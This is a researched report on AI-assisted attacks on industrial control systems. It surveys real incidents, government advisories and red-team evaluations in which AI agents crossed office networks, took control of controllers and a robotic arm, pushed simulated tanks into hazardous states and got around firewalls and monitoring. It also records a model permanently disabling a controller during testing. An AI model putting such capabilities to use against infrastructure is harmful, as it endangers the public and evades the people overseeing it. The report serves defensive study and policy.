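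In its summary of the report, Dragos states that the intruder "had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The evidence doesn't establish that the intruder lacked this knowledge, because someone looking for taxpayer records would have little reason to show it. Elsewhere Dragos writes more carefully that the intruder "did not demonstrate" such knowledge. The AI provided only the knowledge needed to recognize a target, which is a small part of what an attacker would need to damage one.

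One of Dragos's two main conclusions was that AI makes OT more visible to intruders who are already inside an office network. Dragos points out that many more attackers work on office IT than on OT. Some of them have probably left machinery alone because they never noticed it or didn't recognize it. An AI model that identifies the machinery removes that protection, even if the attackers learn nothing about how it works.

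An attacker who notices a target may still have no reason to pursue it. The Monterrey intruder lost interest after the password guesses failed, but a ransomware gang might have persisted, since a utility that can't run its plant is under more pressure to pay.

Dragos also concluded that current AI models had added no new OT-specific capability, and wrote that it had not seen attackers use AI that could compromise and disrupt infrastructure on its own. It based these conclusions on the cases it knew of by May 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since. An AI model that let any beginner use every published technique would add no new capability by this standard, but it could still make attacks much more common. The laboratories that struggled to copy the TEA laser mostly lacked knowledge that other people already had.

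Dragos has a commercial interest in how utilities interpret the case. It advertises "visibility and threat detection for OT environments" on its sales page, *Your Partner in OT Cybersecurity*, and its report recommends that utilities buy much the same thing because, it says, prevention alone is becoming less effective. Monterrey is an odd example of this, because prevention worked there. Dragos's commercial interest makes its second conclusion more believable, since a firm that sells protection gains little by playing down what attackers can do with AI.

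### Sabotage software that AI may have written

AI may also have been used to make ZionSiphon, the defective software aimed at Israeli water plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls it a poor attempt to generate an industrial weapon with a language model and says the code shows "little to no knowledge" of desalination. *ZionSiphon* by Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, likewise finds that the code was structured to resemble industrial malware but did not reflect the necessary understanding of the field.

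If Dragos is right about the software's origin, the developers got a program that looked convincing but not the process knowledge to make it work. That resembles the trial with laboratory novices, many of whom followed bad advice because they couldn't recognize it. But it isn't publicly known which model the developers used or what they asked for, and the program may have failed because the model was old or the user was lazy. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a competent engineer could produce with a good model.

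### The August 2026 advisory

On August 19, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat* that attackers were using AI to develop tools against a widely used family of industrial controllers. The agencies reported that the attackers were looking for poorly protected controllers in the United States. They had AI write scripts based on public information about the devices, and used such scripts to read data from controllers and write data to them. The industries they targeted most included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

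The agencies assessed that the attackers were "likely" carrying out long-term reconnaissance to improve their techniques and prepare to disrupt infrastructure later. Greig (2026) noted in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the agencies did not name a culprit.

The agencies did not confirm any physical effects. They listed equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible results of such an intrusion. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". However, the attackers did more than observe, since they also wrote data to controllers.

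The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that attackers need to write working scripts. They gave no figures and didn't explain how they knew AI had written the scripts. They may have had secret intelligence, but outsiders can't check it. The claim is plausible, because AI models are good at programming and the information was public.

Writing such a script mostly takes explicit knowledge of the controller. If Help Net Security is right that the hard part is predicting the machine's response, AI has helped attackers with a step that was not very hard to begin with.

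The attackers' reconnaissance may matter more than their scripts. The agencies said the attackers were using their access to learn about the sites they had broken into, which would give them knowledge that no AI model has from its training. They were also testing their methods against particular models of controller. When thousands of owners use the same equipment, attackers can practice on one owner's controllers and use what they learn on another's, but this teaches them less about the pumps or furnaces attached to the controllers.

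Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He described the reported activity as the first half of an operation and said the second half would take little effort. He is probably right about interruptions, since attackers have often stopped plants with little understanding of them. His claim is less certain for lasting damage, because the attackers in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia had already done the first half with a government's resources, and neither group caused lasting damage.

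No later case of attackers using AI to get into OT appears to have become public by early December 2026. In November, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) collected the views of security specialists, who thought AI was dramatically lowering the barriers to attacking OT. Most of them presumably see more attacks than the public does, but their companies sell security.

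### What incidents can and can't reveal about AI

The Monterrey case shows that a general-purpose AI model can recognize an industrial system without a human expert's help. A failed attempt doesn't prove that something is impossible, especially when an ordinary obstacle such as a password stopped it. No published case clearly shows someone without engineering knowledge gaining control of equipment and then either using AI to cause the damage they had planned or failing because the AI's engineering advice was bad.

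Even a successful attack wouldn't show how much AI had helped, because nobody can rerun it without AI to compare. Dragos says that finding the industrial system by hand would have taken considerably longer, but this is an experienced company's estimate, not a measurement. Researchers can make such comparisons more easily in controlled tests, which they have begun to run on attacks against power and water systems (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*).

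The public cases are also an unusual sample. Gambit found the Monterrey intruder's conversations because they were exposed online, and a more careful intruder would not have left them there. AI companies are the other main source of cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. A company can examine accounts on its own service, but it can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer. A state preparing to sabotage a power station therefore has a strong reason to use a downloaded model.

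When investigators have only the attack software, they may have to guess from its style whether AI wrote it. This is easier when the code is clumsy, because a skilled programmer corrects the AI's mistakes and removes its telltale comments. Attacks that investigators attribute to AI will therefore tend to look amateurish, and some competent ones will pass as human work. Investigators may also mistake a person's bad code for AI's.

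Successful attacks may go unreported, or the reports may omit the attackers' methods. In August 2026 The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown when Sabin wrote. A specialist at Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers had carried out the attacks on American water systems. The shutdown was a more serious interruption than any known to have involved AI, but there is no public evidence on whether AI played a part in it.

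Official counts are slow and incomplete as well. CISA took weeks to say how many American water systems attackers had targeted in July. Experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that more states were probably affected than had reported attacks, since utilities across the country use the same equipment. The agencies behind the August advisory warned that some owners may not realize their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor has remote access to them. Those owners are unlikely to notice a quiet intruder, let alone find out what software the intruder used.

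Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps. The OECD's entry on Monterrey, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), is based on a news article, so an attack that never reached the press would be missing. A rise in entries might mean that attackers are using AI more, or only that journalists have started asking about it.

As AI becomes a normal programming tool, investigators will learn less from finding that an attacker used it, just as they would learn little today from finding that an attacker used a search engine. They would learn much more from the attacker's questions, because someone who asks what a controller is knows less than someone who asks how a particular pump behaves when its valve closes early.

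## Tests of AI agents on simulated and laboratory plants

Researchers running a controlled test can decide what an AI agent knows at the start, for example by withholding a plant's drawings, and they can repeat an attempt and count the failures. Investigators of a real intrusion like the one at Monterrey can only guess what the agent knew at the start. Several organizations ran controlled tests in 2026, some on a cyber range (a simulated network for testing or practicing attack and defense) and others on real controllers in a laboratory.

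### Getting through the office network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated test environment called Cooling Tower, in which models attempt a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In March 2026, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt completed more than three.

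Later results cast doubt on whether a lack of industrial knowledge explains those scores. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the range's IT sections, so its failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got stuck on the IT steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. As at Monterrey, ordinary computer obstacles stopped these attempts before they could test what the AI understood about machinery.

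AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had received by May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete it. AISI does not appear to have published Cooling Tower scores for later models. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 60 percent. It is also hard to say how much process knowledge the model needed, because the score counts completed steps and some of those were ordinary IT.

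Any single test score may soon be out of date because AI models are improving quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The March paper found that letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59 percent. An attacker can buy that improvement without learning anything about computers or plants.

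In December AISI published results from a much harder office network, called Zero Energy. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that it imitates the network of an invented company with valuable research to protect. Despite its name, the range contains no industrial process. AISI built it with help from SpecterOps, a security company, hardened it, and planted no route for an attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

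AISI listed many ways in which Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion. The network also lacked recent security updates and one of Windows' protections, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, IT had stopped the best models at Cooling Tower in April, and by December the best models could get through a network designed to resist them. A plant that depends on its office network to keep intruders away from its machinery has probably lost some protection, regardless of how much AI agents know about that machinery.

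The Astra models' methods are also relevant to the dispute about skill. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. That resembles the diagnosis of undocumented failures, which Jia and colleagues at SecureBio estimated takes a laboratory scientist years to learn. However, the models worked in software, where experiments were quick and failed ones did no damage.

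#### The person giving the instructions

An agent's user may need very little expertise. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, began with a RAND study in which people attempted hacking puzzles with help from August 2025 chatbots. The chatbots did not improve their performance by a statistically significant amount. Even technically trained participants almost never solved the harder puzzles within the eight-hour limit.

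The researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available by April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened mainly when a program hung.

That contrast does not show exactly what the title suggests, because the researchers typed the instructions themselves and nobody observed novices using agents. The models had also improved since the first study, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from letting the AI do the work rather than from a better AI. At least one solution did not start from scratch, because the agent used progress that an earlier agent had left on the target.

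The RAND result still shows a limit of the biology trial with 153 novices, which could not measure what an agent does without relying on its user's understanding. But none of the RAND puzzles involved a plant, where an agent would have to know what its commands did to the equipment.

### What "unfamiliar" meant

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested agents on real industrial equipment in Chantilly, Virginia. Its laboratory represents a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that AI models met all eight objectives the firm defined. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved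 it.

In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend 2026), "unfamiliar" describes the site, and probably not the types of equipment. Booz Allen gave the models only the boundaries of the network's sections, with no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT, so they started with almost no information about the site. But their training data presumably covered a good deal about industrial equipment in general, because manufacturers publish manuals and AI models are trained on published text. Similarly, an experienced engineer visiting a factory for the first time recognizes most of the machines but has to find out how the owner has connected them.

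The models found that out on their own. According to Pogorelec, they mostly did things a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. This is good evidence that agents can quickly collect the site knowledge that a network reveals, such as which devices are present and what they are for. A laboratory has much less of the knowledge that a network doesn't reveal, such as what was changed in decades of undocumented repairs or which gauge a caretaker has learned to ignore.

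Moving the arm required little process knowledge. The model didn't have to predict how a chemical reaction or a water system would respond over the next hour, although an arm that moves when it shouldn't could injure somebody next to it. Booz Allen's rules also made the models wait for a person's approval before any physical action. The 16 minutes therefore measure how long one model took to reach the controls, and are weak evidence of how long it would have taken to do damage.

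In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models down or flagged their activity, one controller at first rejected a command, and an equipment setting blocked a remote start during one run. The models often found ways around these obstacles. It isn't clear whether anyone was trying to stop the models when the monitoring tools flagged them. The headline result also counts objectives rather than attempts, so it doesn't show how often a model failed before reaching one.

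Booz Allen sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in its findings on both the threat and the remedy. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* covers the firm's earlier study of 18 American and Chinese models. The firm said its "counter AI playbooks" had cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 percent in testing, and it added another tool to its range.

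#### A test that needed deeper knowledge of one device

AI did less well when the task required detailed knowledge of how a controller works inside. In late summer 2026, the security company Forescout reported that it had used Claude to adapt an attack on a known flaw from one controller to a similar one. Its researchers supplied a working attack on the first controller, as well as the second controller itself and a copy of its built-in software.

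Claude succeeded, but only after a researcher steered it away from dead ends and corrected false leads. The final stage of development took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Its head of research, Daniel dos Santos, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude needed help with "what to exploit and how".

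Some steps were much harder for Claude than others. After it got past the main obstacle, it produced two working variations in 12 minutes. When the researchers then asked for something more ambitious, Claude permanently disabled the controller. Some saboteurs would be satisfied with that result. The attackers who erased control devices at Polish wind and solar sites, for example, probably left some of them beyond repair. But an attacker who wanted to keep controlling the machinery would have lost access to it and given the staff a reason to investigate.

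Booz Allen's task was different because the models in Chantilly mostly used functions that the equipment already offered and did not need to understand its inner workings at this level. Forescout points out that attackers still have easier ways to achieve many effects on OT, so the difficulty of its test protects a plant only if the owner has closed them off.

Forescout used two Claude models that were already behind the frontier. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the better of the two completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview. A repeat of Forescout's test with late-2026 models would probably need less human help. Like Dragos after Monterrey, Forescout reported that AI had struggled even though it sells security, so that part of its account is easier to believe than its forecasts.

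### From control to a physical effect

The know-how explanation predicts that an attacker who controls the equipment but doesn't understand the process will usually fail to cause the damage they want. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *PLCBench*. They connected four commercial controllers to computer simulations of four processes involving the level or temperature of liquid in tanks.

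Each agent had network access to a controller, a description of the process, and live readings from it. The agent's goal was to push the process into a hazardous condition and hold it there for 30 seconds. It could take up to 100 actions. The researchers withheld the controller's program and didn't tell the agent which of the controller's stored values affected which part of the process.

Five AI models attempted each of the 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. The agents reached the goal in 75 runs, or 31 percent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15 each. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with every combination, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only nine.

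One of the two main reasons the agents failed was that they never obtained a valid reading from the controller. This happened in 98 runs, mostly because the agents could not work out how to communicate with two of the four devices. Zhou and colleagues call this gap in explicit knowledge friction rather than lasting protection. When the researchers gave the agents a single common way to communicate with a software version of the controller, the agents got as far as changing a value that mattered to the process in all 60 runs.

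In another 62 runs the agents changed such a value but did not achieve the goal, which is the failure that the know-how explanation predicts. It was common among the weaker models, which together reached the goal in 37 of the 97 runs in which they changed a relevant value. GPT-5.5 reached it in 38 of 40. So most of the models lacked the process knowledge these tasks required in most attempts, but GPT-5.5, the best model, almost always had enough.

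More complicated processes were harder to push into the chosen condition. When the agents had changed a relevant value, they succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with a single tank and 11 of 33 with four connected tanks. Seeing more of what the process was doing raised their success rate after a relevant change from 44 to 64 percent, in a separate comparison that left out the simplest process and the two difficult controllers.

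Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need full knowledge of a particular target beforehand, because capable agents can recover it by interacting with the system. The results support this conclusion for small processes like these. GPT-5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions, without drawings, a former employee to ask or months of preparation. If the same were true of real plants, withholding site knowledge would protect them much less than Swire's argument about first attacks suggests.

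But the agents learned by experimenting on the process they were attacking, which they could do because nobody was watching it. Zhou and colleagues did not test how operators would respond, and they left out damage to equipment and effects on the rest of a plant. Holding a simulated tank in a hazardous condition for 30 seconds does not show that the agents could wreck a real one, which might have a mechanical relief valve or an overflow pipe. The simulated process, with four tanks, was also much simpler than a refinery.

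The study is still the strongest of these tests as evidence about process knowledge. The researchers scored each run from independent records of the controller and the simulated process rather than from the agents' own reports, and they were not selling protection. The best model they used was older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself failed at Zero Energy where the Astra models succeeded, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

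### Plans that nobody carried out

In October 2026 the security-testing company Frenos published a study of whether AI models could plan an attack on industrial systems, without having to carry it out. Sabin reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts.

Frenos gave the models information about potential targets and asked them to plan the steps toward a specific objective. The models didn't have to discover the site knowledge themselves, as Booz Allen's models did, or deal with a controller that rejected a command. A plan that is correct on paper can still fail because a password has changed or a pump is out for repair. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment likewise produced a credible weapon design without having to make any parts.

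Small errors also compound when an agent carries out a plan, as they do over the steps of a laboratory procedure. An agent that notices its mistakes can limit this effect. Booz Allen's models recovered from some dead ends, but Frenos's test could not measure that ability.

Success rates varied widely between models. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run privately) came from outside the United States and scored 36.2 percent. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scorers lacked knowledge or refused more often.

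The open-weight score may be the most important of these for weaker attackers, because no AI company can watch how they use a downloaded model. If an open-weight model reached 90 percent, a small group could get explicit knowledge of how to structure an attack without anyone noticing. The group would still have to obtain the kind of information about its target that Frenos had supplied.

### Missing defenders and cheap mistakes

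None of these tests is known to have included skilled staff trying to stop the agent. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. Zero Energy and Booz Allen's factory had automated protection, which is more realistic, but a waterworks also has operators who may notice a problem with a tank and take over by hand. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, though they admit that such tests would cost much more to build and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

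The absence of defenders makes each attempt easier and also gives an attacker more attempts. If the newer Mythos Preview has a 30 percent chance of completing Cooling Tower, and its attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83 percent of the time. If the first failure alerted staff who then locked it out, its chance would stay at 30 percent. That difference is largely due to the defenders, and tests that allow unlimited retries without penalty don't measure it.

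Because mistakes had few consequences in these tests, the agents may have looked more knowledgeable than they were. An expert who understands a process may need only one change to produce an effect, while an agent without that understanding can try several and keep the one that works. A test that checks only the end result gives both the same score. On a real plant, trial and error leaves many more traces. The PLCBench prompt limited how fast agents could send requests and asked them to change one thing at a time, but they could still experiment.

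The tests probably understated the threat in other ways. Frenos used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better one could have improved their results. AISI likewise thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could improve performance at Zero Energy, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A low score may reflect the setup as much as the model. Booz Allen deliberately tested models without supporting software in its earlier study of office networks, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding a small amount changed the firm's ranking of the models.

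Who ran the tests is another reason to treat the results with care. Booz Allen, Frenos and Forescout all sell security to the kind of organization that their results might frighten. AISI, RAND and the university researchers don't, and they also published fuller accounts of their tests' limits. But the commercial and independent tests agree on the main point, that agents can now do much of the IT work of reaching a plant's controls and can learn a fair amount about an undefended system once they are there.

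Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack might disrupt an essential service, because industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. The spies who used Havex reportedly shut down a plant by accident in 2014 when they only wanted information. An agent probing a waterworks by trial and error could likewise cut off a town's water by accident, but a test that scored only the intended objective would record the run as a failure.

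## Operators' own know-how and what AI does to it

The tests of AI agents apparently left out experienced operators, who know things about their plant that an intruder doesn't. They may notice that a pump sounds wrong, doubt a screen that shows a normal reading, or run equipment by hand when its computers fail. Much of this is tacit knowledge, or site knowledge that nobody has written down. It can protect a plant even from an expert attacker.

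Staff themselves noticed some of the attacks on machinery, as at Maroochy Shire and in one of the Israeli refrigeration incidents. About 30 percent of the incidents that Dragos responded to in 2025 began with a "hunch" that something was wrong, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In most of these cases, though, nobody had recorded the network data needed to confirm a cyberattack.

Operators also miss many incidents. In a SANS survey reported in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026), operators noticed 20 percent of incidents and dedicated monitoring tools found 38 percent. Operators would see no sign of an intruder who was only copying files.

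Operators' know-how is harder to apply when displays show false readings, as they did in Stuxnet and the 2026 attacks on American controllers. An operator who sees only the screen may well believe it. Someone standing next to the machine can compare the reading with the machine's noise, its heat or a mechanical gauge, but has to know what those are normally like.

### The 2015 blackout in Ukraine

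On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They did it by opening breakers (large switches) at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers, as CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* notes.

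At one company, operators saw the cursors on their screens moving to open the breakers. They could tell something was wrong, but not in time to prevent the outage. The attackers had spent six months learning how the operators worked, according to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*. They also tried to slow the recovery by erasing computers, flooding a call center with calls and destroying devices that the control rooms needed to operate the substations remotely.

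The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to work the substations by hand, which restored power within six hours. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, explain that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. But engineers were still running the substations manually more than two months later, and Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* puts the loss of automation at almost a year.

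The attackers who cut power in Ukraine had studied the grid's operators closely but still couldn't keep the power off for a full day. We can't tell how much the recovery owed to the crews' skill and how much to the old equipment, since neither would have been much use without the other. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center (E-ISAC), calls the Ukrainian response impressive but rates the outage's effect on the national grid as low.

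SANS and E-ISAC also point out that automation made the three companies attractive targets, because it let someone open many breakers remotely. They warn that the same methods could work in other countries. Manual recovery might not work there if the owners have removed the manual controls or no longer employ enough people to visit every substation. It would also be harder at a refinery, because a refinery needs constant adjustment, while a crew can close a breaker and leave it closed.

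### How long a plant could run by hand

In its 2026 survey, SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without the central control system. Of the 696 people surveyed, only 15 percent said they were fully capable of this, 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent did not know, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. For comparison, the water works in Minot, North Dakota, ran manually for about 16 hours after its ransomware attack, and the Ukrainian companies had to do so for months.

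The many "don't know" answers may partly reflect who took the survey. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton calls them industrial security professionals. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that the four most common jobs among the previous year's respondents were all in cybersecurity. A security analyst may not know what the operators can do manually. Some processes are also too fast or complicated for anyone to run by hand, so the best response to losing the control system is to shut them down safely.

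In a 2023 SANS survey, 56 percent of organizations had a documented and practiced plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyberattack. Manual ability has not necessarily fallen sharply since then, because a plan for reduced operation may cover only a few hours. Seven security vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, and they and SANS stand to gain if companies feel unprepared.

Senior security executives were far more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, using isolated control systems or, for a time, manual controls. Hinton cautions that SANS doesn't say how many executives answered and that the two groups were asked different questions. Losing the office network is also less serious than losing the control system, so both groups could be right.

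But the executives are confident without having practiced much with the people who would do the work. They said enterprise IT security staff must attend 83 percent of incident drills, but plant managers and frontline operators must attend only 58 percent. In the 2025 survey, organizations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report being well prepared. Christopher takes this as a reason to involve technicians, though well-run companies may be more likely both to include them and to be well prepared.

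### Losing practice to AI

AI could weaken manual skills by giving operators fewer chances to use them. In early December 2025, CISA and Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) released joint principles for using AI in operational technology (OT) with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Sivesind, 2025, *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*). The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may also overlook safety problems that the AI has missed.

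The principles recommend keeping people involved in important decisions and limiting AI's direct control of equipment when no person is supervising it. Plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies also advise training staff to check AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

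CISA and ASD's ACSC argue that human oversight also keeps people trained for emergencies, but that depends on what the oversight involves. Someone who approves an AI's recommendations all day gets practice in judging them, but little in opening a stiff valve or restarting a pump by hand. Regular manual drills would maintain those skills more directly, though they take staff time and may interrupt production.

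The agencies say skill loss may happen, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause of today's limited manual ability. Rob Demain, who runs a British security company, said in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that industry's use of AI was still limited. Ordinary automation had already been replacing manual work for decades. The Ukrainian companies were unusual in having kept the old controls.

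An AI assistant could also help operators during an attack, for example by finding the right emergency procedure. But if it relies on the same falsified readings as the operators' screens, it may repeat them and add a convincing explanation. It may also be unavailable if staff have disconnected the network to keep the attackers out.

### Recording what experienced staff know

In the 2026 SANS survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Only 5 percent said they had no such dependence. The survey covered industry in general, not just utilities, and it measured dependence on a few people, not how many workers are about to retire. Still, it suggests that many plants could lose essential site knowledge through one or two ordinary retirements. The loss could be expensive, as it was when the US nuclear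 weapons program had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

Automation suppliers hold some of the know-how that operators need. If their main automation supplier disappeared, 58 percent of respondents expected to shut down or be unable to operate within a year. They depend on that supplier much as the school depends on the boiler manufacturer's technician.

A utility can try to keep its experts' knowledge by interviewing them, collecting their notes and repair records, and connecting an AI model to the material. A new employee could then ask the model why a gauge reads high and learn that it has done so since 2009. But the interviews would capture only what the experts can put into words and think to mention, so they work best for what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

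Machine learning might capture some of the rest. The caretaker who hears that a boiler's burner needs cleaning can't describe the sound, but he could listen to recordings and mark the ones that worry him. A model might learn to recognize the sound from those examples. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a related use, in which AI uses past sensor readings to predict when equipment will need maintenance. They also warn that rare, safety-related situations are hard to capture in the data. Experienced operators are often most useful in those situations.

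Recording what a veteran operator knows preserves it after the operator retires, but it also creates a file that someone can steal. Previously, an attacker would have had to recruit the operator or watch the plant for a long time to learn the same things. Legal protection of documents wouldn't stop a hacker from copying the file. The agencies warn that attackers can use centralized operating data to create a "more targeted engineering impact".

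An AI system built to explain the plant to new employees might also explain it to an intruder. If the owner keeps the file on the plant up to date for employees, anyone who steals it also gets current information.

The Ukrainian case shows how much attackers can gain by putting their expertise into software. Dragos says the 2015 attack took 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work. It says the attackers then built their expertise into CRASHOVERRIDE, which they used in Kyiv in 2016. The software could do the same work in 45 seconds.

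For most plants, the benefit of recording this knowledge probably outweighs the risk, because every expert eventually leaves and the file may never be stolen. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the most sensitive material on paper or on a computer with no outside connection. Staff will also need an offline copy in case they have to disconnect the network during an attack.

### Plant problems given to public AI models

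According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky's researchers worry that industrial companies are taking their OT problems to public AI models, and that the knowledge that builds up there will eventually help attackers. For example, an engineer might paste in part of a control program and ask why a pump keeps stopping. The concern is plausible, but Help Net Security gives no figures for how often this happens and doesn't link any attack to information leaked this way.

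An attacker could get such information by stealing or finding an engineer's stored AI conversations, which would contain real site knowledge. Gambit's researchers found the Monterrey intruder's stored conversations.

The AI company might also train later models on the conversations. Thousands of questions about pumps could improve a model's process knowledge, which would help operators as well as attackers. The model seems less likely to reproduce one plant's details, although CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that training can preserve short-lived operating data inside a model. They advise companies not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outsiders, and to set rules in their contracts for how suppliers may use the data. These contracts don't protect data that employees enter through personal accounts.

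### Defenses that work against an expert

Some defenses, such as mechanical relief valves, work no matter how much the attacker knows. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to plan for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them. A company that does this doesn't have to estimate how much an attacker or an attacker's AI agent understands.

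Consequence-driven engineering applies this idea to a whole plant. Engineers begin with the few physical outcomes that would harm the owner most, such as a burst main or a wrecked turbine, and work out how each could happen. They then change the plant so that a computer command alone can't cause it. In the 2025 SANS survey of 330 professionals, 29 percent said their recovery planning included this or a similar approach, and 23 percent said it included considering cyber risks in safety or engineering assessments.

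Such devices can be good value because they also protect against accidents. Suppose one costs $200,000 to install and $10,000 a year to inspect, for a total of $400,000 over 20 years, and would prevent $20 million of damage. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself if the chance of needing it in those 20 years is above 2 percent. That chance includes equipment failures and operators' mistakes as well as cyberattacks.

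Adding protection to an old plant can be much harder than designing it into a new one. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, says that many old systems can't easily be replaced and some can't even be isolated without serious operational problems. Taking them offline to add protection could interrupt power or water. Strand was discussing a report by an industry coalition, which wants better funding for infrastructure operators that can't afford the improvements.

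Older technology has running costs too. Michael Assante, who co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC analysis, and two colleagues argued for returning to older controls for the most important grid operations, according to E&E News. They praised the reliability of old analog relays, which protect circuits without software. But a utility that gives up remote control has to send people to its substations, as the Ukrainian companies did for months, and it needs staff who still know how to test and repair the old devices.

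Mechanical protection also covers only the dangers its designers foresaw. A relief valve can't supply a town with water after an attacker has switched off the pumps. The town needs stored water, as Braham, Minnesota, had in its tower, along with spare parts and people who can restart the pumps.
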